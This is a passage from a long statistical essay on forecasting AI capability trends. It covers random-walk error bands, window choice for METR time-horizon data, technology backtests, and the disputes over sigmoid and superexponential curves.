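Suppose that the yearly shocks are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation K. The sum of τ future shocks has variance τK². The estimated drift is an average of m steps, so its variance is K²/m, and multiplying the drift by τ multiplies this by τ². Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add up:

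error variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term is future noise, which more past data cannot reduce. The second comes from not knowing the slope, and it grows with the square of how far ahead the forecast goes. The two are equal when τ = m, that is, when the forecast goes as many years ahead as the record goes back.

For a forecast five years ahead, the bracket is 5 + 25/5 = 10 with five past steps and 5 + 25/20 = 6.25 with twenty. If the forecaster knew the slope, the bracket would be 5.

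The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same few steps, and a short run of steps can look calm by luck. The correction is to replace the bell curve's multiplier for a 95% interval, 1.96, with one from Student's t-distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which has wider tails. For τ = 5 this gives:

| Past yearly steps (m) | Bracket | Multiplier | 95% interval, in units of K |
|---|---|---|---|
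| 5 | 10 | 2.78 | ± 8.8 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 2.26 | ± 6.2 |
| 20 | 6.25 | 2.09 | ± 5.2 |
| Slope and K known | 5 | 1.96 | ± 4.4 |

With five steps, the interval is twice as wide as it would be if the parameters were known. The ECI has had only three steps since GPT-4. With three, the multiplier is 4.30 and the expected squared error, in units of the estimated K, is infinite.

### Backtests on 53 technologies

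Farmer and Lafond collected cost histories for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. These include transistors, DNA sequencing, solar modules, polyethylene, television sets and Japanese beer. For each technology, they took past years as starting points, fitted the drift and K to the previous five steps, and forecast up to 20 years ahead, producing 6,391 forecasts in all. They divided each error by the estimated K to put all the technologies on one scale, which let them test the method on many short series together. Most of the series were far too short to test it on individually, or even to settle by a formal test whether shocks fade or stay. On average, the random walk gave more accurate forecasts than a fixed line, especially over short periods.

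The squared errors grew with distance roughly as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Farmer and Lafond's explanation is that shocks carry over from one year to the next:

n_t = v_t + θ × v_(t−1)

where v_t is the fresh shock in year t. They found that θ = 0.63 reproduced the errors at nearly every distance. A fresh shock of 1 then raises the level by 1 immediately and by 1.63 after a year. In the error variance, K² is now the variance of n_t, and the bracket τ + τ²/m becomes

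[−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²)

For τ = 5 and m = 20 this comes to 10.7 instead of 6.25. The formula is approximate and less accurate when m is small. Farmer and Lafond widened only the forecast's error band, because adjusting the forecast itself for the carry-over improved it by just a few percent.

A weakness of θ = 0.63 is that Farmer and Lafond chose it because it matched the errors. When they estimated θ separately for each technology and averaged the results, they got about 0.25, which predicts errors that are too small. They rightly say that such short series give poor estimates of θ, but the higher value may also compensate for something missing from the model, such as changes in slope.

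They found little evidence of fat tails. Simulated fat-tailed shocks raised errors mainly at short distances, whereas the real errors were too large at long distances as well. This is only mild reassurance about jumps, because it shows that rare large shocks are not the main reason for the excess error but does not show how often they occur.

Technologies that improved faster were also noisier. Among the five fastest, K ranged from about half of an average year's progress (transistors) to almost all of it (DNA sequencing). These ratios give a rough probability for AI if AI progress is equally noisy for its pace. With three past steps and a K taken from one of these technologies, the error one year ahead has a standard deviation of K × √(1 + 1/3). The chance that next year's reading beats the forecast by a full year of progress is then about 4% with the transistor ratio and 19% with the DNA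 ratio. If the shocks follow a bell curve, these are upper limits on the probability of an abrupt jump of that size, because the lead could also build up over several releases.

### Which years to include

METR uses the fixed-line method, fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon. In January, METR (2026) published doubling times for three windows of data. The right-hand column shows each trend extended by two years.

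| Models released | Doubling time | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 13 times |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days (107 to 161) | 48 times (23 to 113) |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | about 300 times |

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes. Two years of growth would take that to 70 hours at the slowest rate and about 1,600 hours, or 40 working weeks, at the fastest. Both rates are outside the confidence interval that METR published for the middle window.

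The interval is narrower than the disagreement because it measures only how much the doubling time depends on which tasks happen to be in the suite. METR calculates it by redrawing the task families, tasks and attempts at random and refitting the line each time. The calculation assumes that progress since 2023 has had one constant rate and that the rate will continue, which is what one has to judge when choosing a window.

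The choice of tasks can greatly change the estimated trend. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, making the line steeper. Remeasuring mostly the same models raised the implied growth over two years from 21-fold to 48-fold. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

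If the rate of progress never changes, the longest window is best, since a larger m shrinks the slope term. After a change of rate, old data pull the estimate towards a rate that no longer applies. Take an ECI-like series that gained 8 points a year for a long time and has gained 14 a year for exactly one year. A five-step window estimates the gain at 9.2 points, so a two-year forecast is 9.6 points too low on average. A two-step window estimates it at 11 and a one-step window at 14. Adding the variance from the error formula gives the typical (root mean square) error of each two-year forecast:

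| Window | K = 3 points | K = 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 10.8 | 16.5 |
| 2 steps | 8.5 | 17.1 |
| 1 step | 7.3 | 19.6 |

The shortest window forecasts best when the series is calm and the longest when it is noisy, so the right window depends on how large the change in rate is compared with the noise. Both are hard to estimate from a short series. Statistical tests can check whether the rate has changed at all, but they are also less reliable with so few points. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts kept improving as they lengthened the window from 4 steps to 16, but a sharp acceleration like the one in METR's data may require a different choice.

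### How the windows have done so far

So far, the faster rates have fit AI progress better. In March 2025, METR's long-run trend showed time horizons doubling about every seven months, which implies 2.4-fold growth in nine months. Over the next nine months, they grew about sixfold, according to a post on the measure's limitations by one of its main authors, who also warned that many people overstate its precision (METR, 2026).

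GPT-6 Astra, released a little over nine months after Claude Opus 4.5, provides a second, rougher check. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5's horizon using the three windows in METR's January table gives forecasts of 15, 24 and 49 hours for Astra. Faisal reported about a work week, or 40 hours, which is closest to the 49-hour forecast from the shortest window. But one model isn't enough to show which window forecasts best, especially since Opus 4.5's own interval ran from 170 to 729 minutes, roughly a factor of two either way, and METR changed its tasks between the two models.

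Estimates from short windows have also been unstable. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 to date. Five months later, METR's figure for the whole period since 2024 was 89 days, shorter than either. New tasks explain part of the difference, because the old task suite gave 109 days, and models released after August probably explain much of the rest. Estimates from longer windows barely changed. Dror Poleg, who charts METR's data with models up to April 2026, gives METR's later estimates as about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023.

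The newest estimate comes from the 20 November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. Faisal reported its doubling time as 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which would multiply the horizon by about 100 in two years. That growth is slower than the estimate from January's shortest window and faster than those from the other two. The new estimate is not directly comparable with January's because the new suite has much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

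All these numbers describe tasks that a computer can mark. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extending METR's trend greatly overestimates the length of task that AI can complete in real research. He says the horizon for OpenAI's internal work, at 80% success, grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies. That four-month record is even shorter than METR's, and it measures messy office work rather than benchmark performance. Still, an error band around METR's line covers only future METR scores. Using the line to predict the automation of research requires a second error band for how METR scores relate to that automation, and there is hardly any data to estimate it.

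### Applying the formula to AI

The random walk formula needs readings at regular intervals, but AI companies release models irregularly and METR does not test all of them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record, and in early September the chart still lacked Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. One remedy is to take the best horizon so far on the same date each year. In METR's published values, the best listed model had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, 3.6 minutes in March 2024, 60 minutes in March 2025 and 12 hours in March 2026. The yearly increases are 0.04, 4.1 and 3.6 doublings, with an average of 2.6 and a standard deviation of 2.2. K is therefore 86% of an average year's progress, which is within the range of Farmer and Lafond's five fastest technologies.

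The forecast for March 2027 is then 71 hours. With m = 3 and the Student correction, the 95% interval is 10.9 doublings either way, or from two minutes to over 130,000 hours. Almost all of that width comes from estimating K from three numbers. If K were 2.2, the interval would run from about 2 to 2,200 hours, which is still too wide for most planning.

It is tempting to get more steps by reading the series every quarter. This helps with K, since twelve quarterly steps bring the multiplier down from 4.30 to 2.20. It does nothing for the slope. With independent shocks, each quarter has a shock variance of K²/4, and the forecaster looks 4τ quarters ahead from 4m past steps, so the error variance is

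(K²/4) × (4τ + 16τ²/(4m)) = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

exactly as before. Only more years can pin down the slope. The ECI's 20 frontier records therefore say less about the long-run rate than their number suggests.

The lower ends of both intervals are also impossible, because a record can't fall below 12 hours. A symmetrical bell curve suits the costs in Farmer and Lafond's data, which could rise as well as fall, but a series of records can only stay flat or go up. It stays flat while companies hold models back or METR leaves them untested, then catches up in one step. The flat year after GPT-4 and the fourfold doubling that followed may partly reflect this. Fitting a random walk to records therefore mixes the pace of progress with the timing of releases and tests, so some of the resulting K comes from that timing rather than from technical surprise.

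Measurement error causes a different problem. In a March note, METR (2026) estimated that the choice of tasks alone often leaves a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Removing the publicly available tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7. A random walk forecast starts from the last reading, so it carries any error in that reading forward in full. A fixed line averages over many models, although an error shared by the newest models would still tilt it. Measurement errors fade when the next model is tested, while a real technical advance usually stays. If a series contains both, the forecast should start between the line and the last reading. For Fable 5.2, weighting the two equally gives a forecast of 185 for November 2027. A reading that is too high also tends to make the next step look small, which is the opposite of the carry-over that Farmer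 and Lafond found, so their θ of 0.63 may be wrong for AI.

### When the inputs grow too

Both methods forecast from the date alone. But AI companies have been rapidly increasing the computing power and money behind their models, and time may only be a stand-in for these inputs. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, studied the same difficulty for 51 products. An experience curve, also called Wright's law, links a product's cost to the total number of units ever made. They wrote it in terms of yearly changes:

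change in log cost = ω × (change in log cumulative production) + shock

If cumulative production grows by the same percentage every year, the first term on the right is constant and the equation becomes a random walk with drift. The two models then fit the past equally well and have the same error formula. Production grew smoothly in most of the data, so the two usually forecast about equally well.

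Extending a trend over time and extending it over compute give different forecasts once the growth of inputs changes pace. In an invented example, an AI series gains 14 points a year while training compute doubles twice a year. If compute growth then slows to one doubling a year, the forecast based on time is a gain of 28 points over the next two years, while the forecast based on compute is 14. We cannot use the past data to choose between them because compute grew at a constant rate throughout.

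The general error variance is

σ² × (τ + (total future input growth)² / (sum of squared past yearly input growth))

where σ is the standard deviation of the yearly shock. With five past years at two doublings each and five more years at the same rate, the bracket is 5 + 10²/20 = 10, as in the simple formula. If inputs instead grow at four doublings a year in future, it rises to 5 + 20²/20 = 25. An uneven past would help. Had the past five years brought 0, 4, 0, 4 and 2 doublings, the average would be the same but the bracket for steady future growth would fall to 7.8, because the forecaster could compare fast years with slow ones.

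These intervals assume that the forecaster knows the future inputs, as Lafond and colleagues did in their backtests. In practice, the forecaster must also predict compute and spending, and those forecasts will have errors too. The method also requires that the inputs cause the progress. It is most useful for conditional questions, such as what would happen to capability if investment slowed.

AI may itself be one of the inputs to AI progress. Infobae reports that METR attributed about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to the company's use of AI in its own development, and was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. METR considers the 80% figure very uncertain. But if the mechanism is real, an unusually good model raises the level of the series and also speeds up work on its successors, so a positive shock increases the drift. The standard random walk does not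 include this feedback, which is absent for a product like polyethylene because making it cheaper does not help design the next plant.

### Breaks that nobody modelled

Trends sometimes break, and a sceptic could raise this against any extrapolation. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge several clear examples in their data. They didn't model the breaks, but they didn't remove them either, so their backtest errors include the effect of the breaks. They argue that the breaks were neither large nor common enough to make forecasting impossible.

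This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a trend is useless because it might break. It also gives a practical rule, that the width of an error band should come from the errors of past forecasts rather than from how closely a line fits past data. However, it proves much less for AI.

Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies with hindsight, keeping only those that improved significantly over their whole record. Nuclear electricity, whose cost rose, was one of the 13 they excluded. A forecaster in the middle of a trend does not know which group the technology will end up in. The selection removes some of the worst breaks, those after which improvement stopped or reversed.

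Their technologies also improved more slowly. DNA sequencing, the fastest, had a yearly drift of 0.84 in natural logarithms, so its cost more than halved each year. On the same scale, the drift of METR's horizon has been about 1.29 since 2019 and about 2.86 since 2024. The comparison is loose because one trend measures cost in dollars and the other measures task length in minutes. But a forecaster who applies the 53 technologies' record to AI still assumes that AI's trend breaks no more often or severely than theirs did, even though AI is measured differently and may be improving faster than all of them.

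Even if that assumption is right, the test measured average performance over thousands of forecasts. A method can give reliable intervals across 53 technologies overall and still fail badly on the few whose trends broke. An insurer covering all of them can absorb those failures, but a government preparing for AI has only one series to get right, and its largest losses may come in the years when the trend breaks.

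## Choosing between curves that fit the same few points

A straight line through the logarithm of METR's time horizon means exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time. Two other curves can fit the same record. In S-shaped growth, the horizon grows exponentially at first, then flattens towards a ceiling. In superexponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the last. The invented example below shows all three curves through a horizon that rose from 1 hour to 16 hours in two years.

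| Horizon in hours | 2 years ago | 1 year ago | Now | In 1 year | In 2 years | In 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped, ceiling of 160 hours | 1.0 | 4.1 | 15.8 | 50 | 105 | 142 |
| Exponential | 1.0 | 4.0 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Each doubling 5% shorter | 1.0 | 3.7 | 16 | 82 | 526 | 4,541 |

Over the past two years, the curves never differ by more than 10%. METR's time horizon estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, so we could not tell these curves apart using a handful of real measurements. But three years later, the highest curve is 32 times the lowest.

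The choice of curve also determines what counts as a jump. Suppose a model released two years from now has a horizon of 526 hours. That would be one doubling, or six months, ahead of the exponential curve, exactly on trend for the third curve, and impossible on the S-shaped curve.

### Why a ceiling is hard to see

The usual S-shaped curve is the logistic, or sigmoid:

h(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

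Here L is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate and t0 is the date of the bend, when the curve has reached half its ceiling. Long before the bend, the curve is almost the same as the exponential L × e^(−k × t0) × e^(kt). The ceiling and the bend affect early values only through the product L × e^(−k × t0), so a higher ceiling with a later bend fits just as well. The exact relation is

h = exponential × (1 − h/L)

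A logistic series that has reached 1% of its ceiling is 1% below the exponential that matches its early growth, and one that has reached 10% is 10% below. The gap becomes a factor of two only at the bend, halfway to the ceiling. If single readings are typically wrong by a factor of two, a forecaster who averages four independent ones can expect to notice the shortfall a little over one doubling before the bend.

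If a horizon is now 12 hours, doubles every four months, and has a ceiling of 1,000 hours, it is 1.2% below the exponential curve and will bend in about two years. If the ceiling is 10,000 hours, it is 0.12% below and will bend in a little over three years. No one can measure a horizon precisely enough to tell the two cases apart.

A Bayesian reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, found the same problem in METR's real results. It jointly estimated each task's difficulty and each AI's ability, using four different curves for how ability changes over time. All four fitted about equally well, but they gave very different dates for reaching a 50% horizon of one month or of 125 years.

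| Shape of ability over time | One month (average estimate) | 125 years (average estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential horizon) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-shaped | almost never | almost never |

The reanalysis also included a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date. A Bayesian fit starts with a guess and updates it using the data, but here the estimated date barely changed from the initial guess.

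The fit scores came from leave-one-out testing, which predicts each result from all the others. Because the others include results from later models, the test measures how well a curve fills gaps, not how well it forecasts. Adding METR's older models, which go back to 2019, produced a visible kink that no single smooth curve fit well.

### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

A backtest is closer to what a forecaster has to do. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (16 April 2026) used one to compare eight curves on four capability series: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, and two indices, one built from several mathematics benchmarks and the other from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

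The slowest of the eight candidates was a single straight line. The next was a pair of independent lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, followed by a line that could break once at a date the fitting software chose. The other five were smooth curves that speed up: a line with a logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Because the METR series was already in logarithms, fitting an exponential to it means that the horizon itself grows much faster than exponentially.

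Epoch fitted each curve to the early data only, measured its errors on all the later data, then added one more observation and repeated. The first fits stopped at June 2024 for ECI, January 2024 for METR, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch measured errors on the next model and over 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, and chose in advance to use six months as the main test.

It also prepared the data in four ways. One used only record-setting models, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two used daily values, one holding the best score flat between records and the other drawing a line from each record to the next. The line prevents a burst of releases from looking like faster progress. The main conclusions were the same in all four versions.

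Progress on the ECI, METR's horizon and the mathematics index had clearly sped up compared with a straight line fitted from 2023 onwards. The pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, performed best across the three. Reasoning models started with a one-off step up (a level shift), and their line then rose roughly two to three times as fast as the line for other models (a slope change).

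WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch suggests that this is because models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

The three series that did accelerate consist mostly of programming and mathematics. Companies have deliberately worked on both, and both suit reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) because a computer can check the answers. Epoch warns that tasks with less checkable answers may not have sped up as much. It also can't say that reasoning itself was the cause. Within a few months, companies began to use much more computing power per answer and more reinforcement learning, and the term "reasoning model" covers all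 of these changes. An earlier Epoch analysis dated the change of pace to April 2024, before any reasoning model was public.

For any single series, several of the accelerating curves did nearly as well as the pair of lines. Suppose a series gained 8 points a year for two years and then 16 a year for two more, giving yearly values of 0, 8, 16, 32 and 48. Two lines fit these values exactly, but a quadratic misses none of them by more than 1.4 points.

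| Forecast | In 6 months | In 1 year | In 2 years | In 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lines | 56 | 64 | 80 | 96 |
| Quadratic | 58 | 69 | 93 | 120 |

The curves are 2 points apart at six months, the forecast horizon of Epoch's main test. That gap is smaller than the error range of a typical ECI score. After three years they are 24 points apart, which is a year and a half of progress at the newer rate.

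The pair of lines also benefited from hindsight, which no backtest can remove. Epoch hid later scores from the fitting software, but the people choosing the candidate curves in 2026 already knew that reasoning models had changed the trend. In August 2024 there were no reasoning models to fit a second line to, so nobody would have had a reason to propose the split. The two lines describe the last jump better than the smooth curves do, but they offer no way to predict another.

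### The sigmoid forecast and what happened next

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 models that METR had marked as state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025). The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. According to Ge and colleagues, METR had also fitted a logistic curve in its original study, but its inflection point was far in the future.

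The difference probably arises because the two fits minimise different errors. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so its errors depend on the ratio between prediction and result. The sigmoid fit minimised the squared error in raw time. If a curve gives 150 minutes for a model that achieved 180, and 2 minutes for one that achieved 4, the first miss is about a quarter of a doubling and the second is a whole doubling. But the squared errors in raw time are 900 and 4, so the first miss counts 225 times as much. A fit in raw time therefore depends almost entirely on the newest few models, and over a short stretch their horizons can look like a straight line, which matches the middle of an S-curve.

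Ge and colleagues reported a mean squared error of 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential. Both numbers are in-sample, so they measure how well the curves match the data used to fit them. The sigmoid also has an extra parameter, and only the sigmoid was fitted to minimise this error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair.

Their second model splits a horizon into two parts:

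horizon = γ1 × base × (1 + γ2 × reasoning)

The base part represents the underlying language model, and the reasoning part represents the training that teaches it to work through problems. Each follows its own sigmoid, and the reasoning part is zero for models without that training. In the fit, the base part reached its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and the reasoning part's was projected for 6 June 2026. Replacing the sigmoids with exponentials made the error 14 times as large, though this too was in-sample.

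The model is based on the idea that a long exponential trend may be a series of S-curves, with each new technology taking over as the last one flattens. Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about a simplified version, a product of evenly spaced sigmoids that grows exponentially at first and then plateaus. The growth rate of this product's logarithm is a sum with one term per sigmoid, equal to the sigmoid's early growth rate times the fraction of its ceiling still to be reached. Every term shrinks over time, so the logarithm's growth rate can never rise. Growth in METR's record did speed up after 2023, and the fitted model can match this only because its reasoning component starts late. The forecast therefore depends on whether another such technology arrives, which Ge and colleagues leave to people who know the field.

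The simple sigmoid soon failed. It reaches half its ceiling at the bend, and GPT-5, released two months after the bend, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. A curve passing close to that point therefore has a ceiling below about 4.6 hours. METR's new tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and raising the ceiling by the same percentage gives about 7.1 hours. In early 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours. That estimate alone is not decisive, because it dropped to just over 7 hours without the public tasks, and METR warned in March that results were becoming more sensitive to the choice of analysis. But the work week that Faisal reported for GPT-6 Astra is more than five times even the higher ceiling.

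In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander plots the next model released after the analysis and uses the analysis's failure to predict its result as his main example of people seeing a plateau too early. He also cites United Nations forecasts that falling birth rates would level off and energy forecasts that solar installation would. He chose these forecasts because they failed, so they do not show how often such forecasts are wrong. He also describes air speed records, which did level off. He argues that anyone who predicts a plateau should explain what will cause it. Without that knowledge, he would expect a trend to continue for about as long as it has already lasted (Lindy's law).

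The two-part model is harder to judge. Its projection stayed close to METR's long-run exponential until about 3 July 2026 and flattened only afterwards. That exponential starts at one hour in March 2025 and doubles every seven months, so it reaches about five hours by July 2026. The record was already 12 hours in March 2026. Both curves were too low before they separated, which shows that the seven-month rate was too slow but does not favour the exponential over the sigmoid. Someone who still believes in a ceiling can refit the sigmoid with a higher one.

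Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. *Position*, the version they presented at a conference, has a more confident title, which states that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially, but it repeats the same aim and calls for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts. The failure of their own curve is good evidence of that fragility and a reason to distrust any bend estimated from a few recent points.

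### The dispute over faster-than-exponential growth

The opposite claim became widely known through *AI 2027*, a scenario published by a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. The scenario's April 2025 timelines model estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. One version of the model extended METR's time horizons and gave 45% weight to a superexponential curve, in which each doubling took 10% less time than the last.

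Such a curve reaches infinity at a finite date. If the first doubling takes time T and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, then infinitely many doublings take

T + rT + r²T + … = T / (1 − r)

With a first doubling of five months, the horizon reaches infinity after 50 months if r = 0.9 and after 100 months if r = 0.95. The starting horizon does not appear in the formula, so a horizon that starts at one second reaches infinity on the same day as one that starts at one hour. It is very hard to estimate r, since the curve with r = 0.95 in the first table was within 7% of the exponential over four doublings. METR made the same criticism of the group's later model. It said there is a good argument that growth will eventually be superexponential, but that the forecast is highly sensitive to exactly how superexponential it is, and there is little data on that.

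In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of the AI 2027 timelines model, arguing that it gave the superexponential curve too much weight, that running it backwards did not reproduce the past, and that many different curves fit METR's data equally well. AI Futures Project accepted the last point in its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, and blamed the poor fit to the past largely on a bug. After the fix, the superexponential version reproduced the past much better, though the group admitted that this was luck, because they had not checked it before publishing. Fixing one bug that titotal found moved the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. All the corrections together, including another critic's, moved it from August 2027 to November 2029 with one forecaster's settings, and reduced the probability of a superhuman coder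 by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

They did not reduce the weight on superexponential growth, and said it should have been above 45%. They have two conceptual reasons. First, an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has, by their definition, an infinite time horizon, and a time horizon can only become infinite in finite time if its growth is superexponential. Second, they think going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks, because long projects all depend on similar abilities, such as planning and correcting one's own mistakes.

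Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, thinks it is unreasonable to give more than about 5% probability to a superexponential fit to the existing measurements. He expects superexponential growth eventually, because AI will speed up AI research, but he thinks the current measurements provide almost no evidence about it. In his view, reinforcement learning for reasoning is a simpler explanation for the faster recent growth. It was new and started with little computing power, so companies could increase that amount very quickly for a while. Once it makes up a large part of the total cost, it can only grow as fast as everything else.

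He also gives a theoretical reason to expect exponential growth. An AI that trains on tasks twice as long gets feedback half as often, so doubling the horizon should take about twice the computing power. If computing power grows exponentially, so should the horizon. In response to the skills argument, he doubts that any general skill lets people do projects of any length, since someone still has to combine the results of ten enormous sub-projects. Chess programs have not improved faster and faster since mastering tactics, though the same reasoning would imply that they should.

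The AI Futures Project replied under his post that the existing data barely distinguish the two shapes. It rejected the chess comparison because the strongest chess programs are far better than any human and may be close to the limits of the game, while the forecast only concerns reaching the level of the best people. So the disagreement is mostly about very long horizons, where the definition matters a great deal.

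METR's horizon uses a fixed success rate of 50%. The alternative is the task length at which an AI does as well as people, who also fail more often on longer tasks. Hilton ran METR's code and published the two numbers that define each success curve, for AIs and for METR's human testers. For the humans, the log-odds of success are 2.55 − 0.39 × log2(minutes). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet they are 4.13 − 0.70 × log2(minutes). The model does better than people on short tasks, but its line falls more steeply, and the two lines cross where log2(minutes) = (4.13 − 2.55) / (0.70 − 0.39) = 5.1, or about 34 minutes. The same calculation for two other models gives:

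| AI | 50% horizon | Length at which it matches the human testers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9 minutes | 4 seconds |
| o1 (December 2024) | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 60 minutes | 34 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet if its slope were 0.39 (invented) | 26 hours | no limit |

From o1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 50% horizon rose by about half, while the human-relative horizon rose about 14-fold. If the model's slope fell to the human value, the human-relative horizon would become infinite while the 50% horizon was still only 26 hours. This property of the scale partly explains why *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, which measured horizons against human reliability, found stronger support for a superexponential curve. In Hilton's numbers, the slope also does not steadily approach the human value. It was 0.49 for GPT-2, 0.51 for o1 and 0.70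 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Hilton objects to the idea of an infinite horizon because any real system is a little less reliable on a ten-million-year task than on a one-million-year task. METR measures the horizon at a fixed 50% success rate, so this decline in reliability keeps it finite. The AI Futures Project's definition avoids the problem by comparing the AI with people, but a forecast using that definition cannot simply extend METR's published numbers.

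The group also expects the ECI to rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) while time horizons grow superexponentially. If so, the relation between ECI scores and the logarithm of the horizon, which Ho and colleagues found to be nearly linear in 2025, should bend upwards for newer models. This prediction would be easier to test because it doesn't require agreement on a date for superhuman coders, but METR would need enough long tasks to measure the newest models.

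Hilton has since raised a possible counterexample to his own view. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown observed that the time humans need for the mathematics problems AI could solve had grown about tenfold a year, from 5 seconds for school problems to 100 minutes for the International Mathematical Olympiad. On that trend he expected AI to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous unsolved questions, in 2028 at the earliest, and he says that it did so in 2026. Some mathematicians spend thousands of hours on a single problem. Tenfold growth from 100 minutes gives about 17 hours after one year and 1,700 after three, so if he is right, AI solved a problem of that size at least two years earlier than the trend predicted.

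That would be a very large jump, but one solved problem doesn't establish a 50% horizon. Laboratories announce their successes, and the problem may have suited AI unusually well. Hilton asks for a study that also counts failed attempts. A commenter replied that Epoch's mathematics scores show no clear acceleration, apart from a possible jump with GPT-6 Astra. The commenter also said that Brown's dates are wrong if one holds the success rate constant.

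Hilton proposed a simple rule for horizons in general: to forecast one year ahead, extend the exponential trend of the last year, and to forecast five years ahead, extend the trend of the last five. GPT-6 Astra provides a rough check on the exponential and superexponential shapes. The table shows two of the earlier nine-month forecasts from Claude Opus 4.5, with a superexponential version of each.

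| First doubling time | Every doubling the same | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 131 days | 24 hours | 27 hours |
| 89 days | 49 hours | 67 hours |

The exponential with the faster rate came closest to the 40 hours that Faisal reported, which fits Hilton's rule, but all four forecasts were within a factor of two of that result. The starting rate mattered more than the curve's shape over these nine months. Hilton claims only that the superexponential fit will predict poorly more than a few years out, which has not been tested yet.

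### How much a backtest can settle

Two things determine whether a backtest picks the right curve: how far apart the forecasts are and how noisy the results are. Suppose that one of two curves is correct, that their forecasts differ by d, and that the results scatter around the correct one with standard deviation s. After n independent tests, the correct curve has the smaller total squared error with probability

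Φ(d × √n / (2s))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. In the earlier example, the two lines and the quadratic differed by about 2 points at six months. If s is also 2 points, four tests favour the correct curve 84% of the time, so the wrong one wins about one time in six. It would take 11 tests, or five and a half years, to reach 95%.

Epoch added one model at a time, but forecasts made a few weeks apart share most of the same later data, so it has fewer independent tests than it might seem. The period from June 2024 to April 2026 fits only three separate six-month windows on the ECI, and only two on WeirdML. Epoch checked how stable its rankings were by dropping individual observations or blocks of days, and counted a curve among the best if it won in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch calls this an approximate technique, not a formal test. Having eight candidates also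 raises the chance that a wrong curve wins by luck.

Longer forecasts separate the curves much better. At two years the two lines and the quadratic are 13 points apart, so even if the noise doubles to 4 points, a single test would identify the correct curve 95% of the time. But another change in how companies train models could make both curves wrong before the two years are up.

Short backtests can still rule out curves that fail badly. The single straight line failed on three of Epoch's four series, and a curve with a ceiling of a few hours failed within months. A forecaster has to weight the remaining curves using arguments about what drives progress, and should publish the weights with the forecast. In the Bayesian reanalysis, the exponential and quadratic curves reach a one-month horizon 10 months apart, so someone planning for that level can prepare for both dates. They reach a 125-year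 horizon 31 months apart, and the S-shaped curve almost never reaches it.

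## Telling a change of trend from noise

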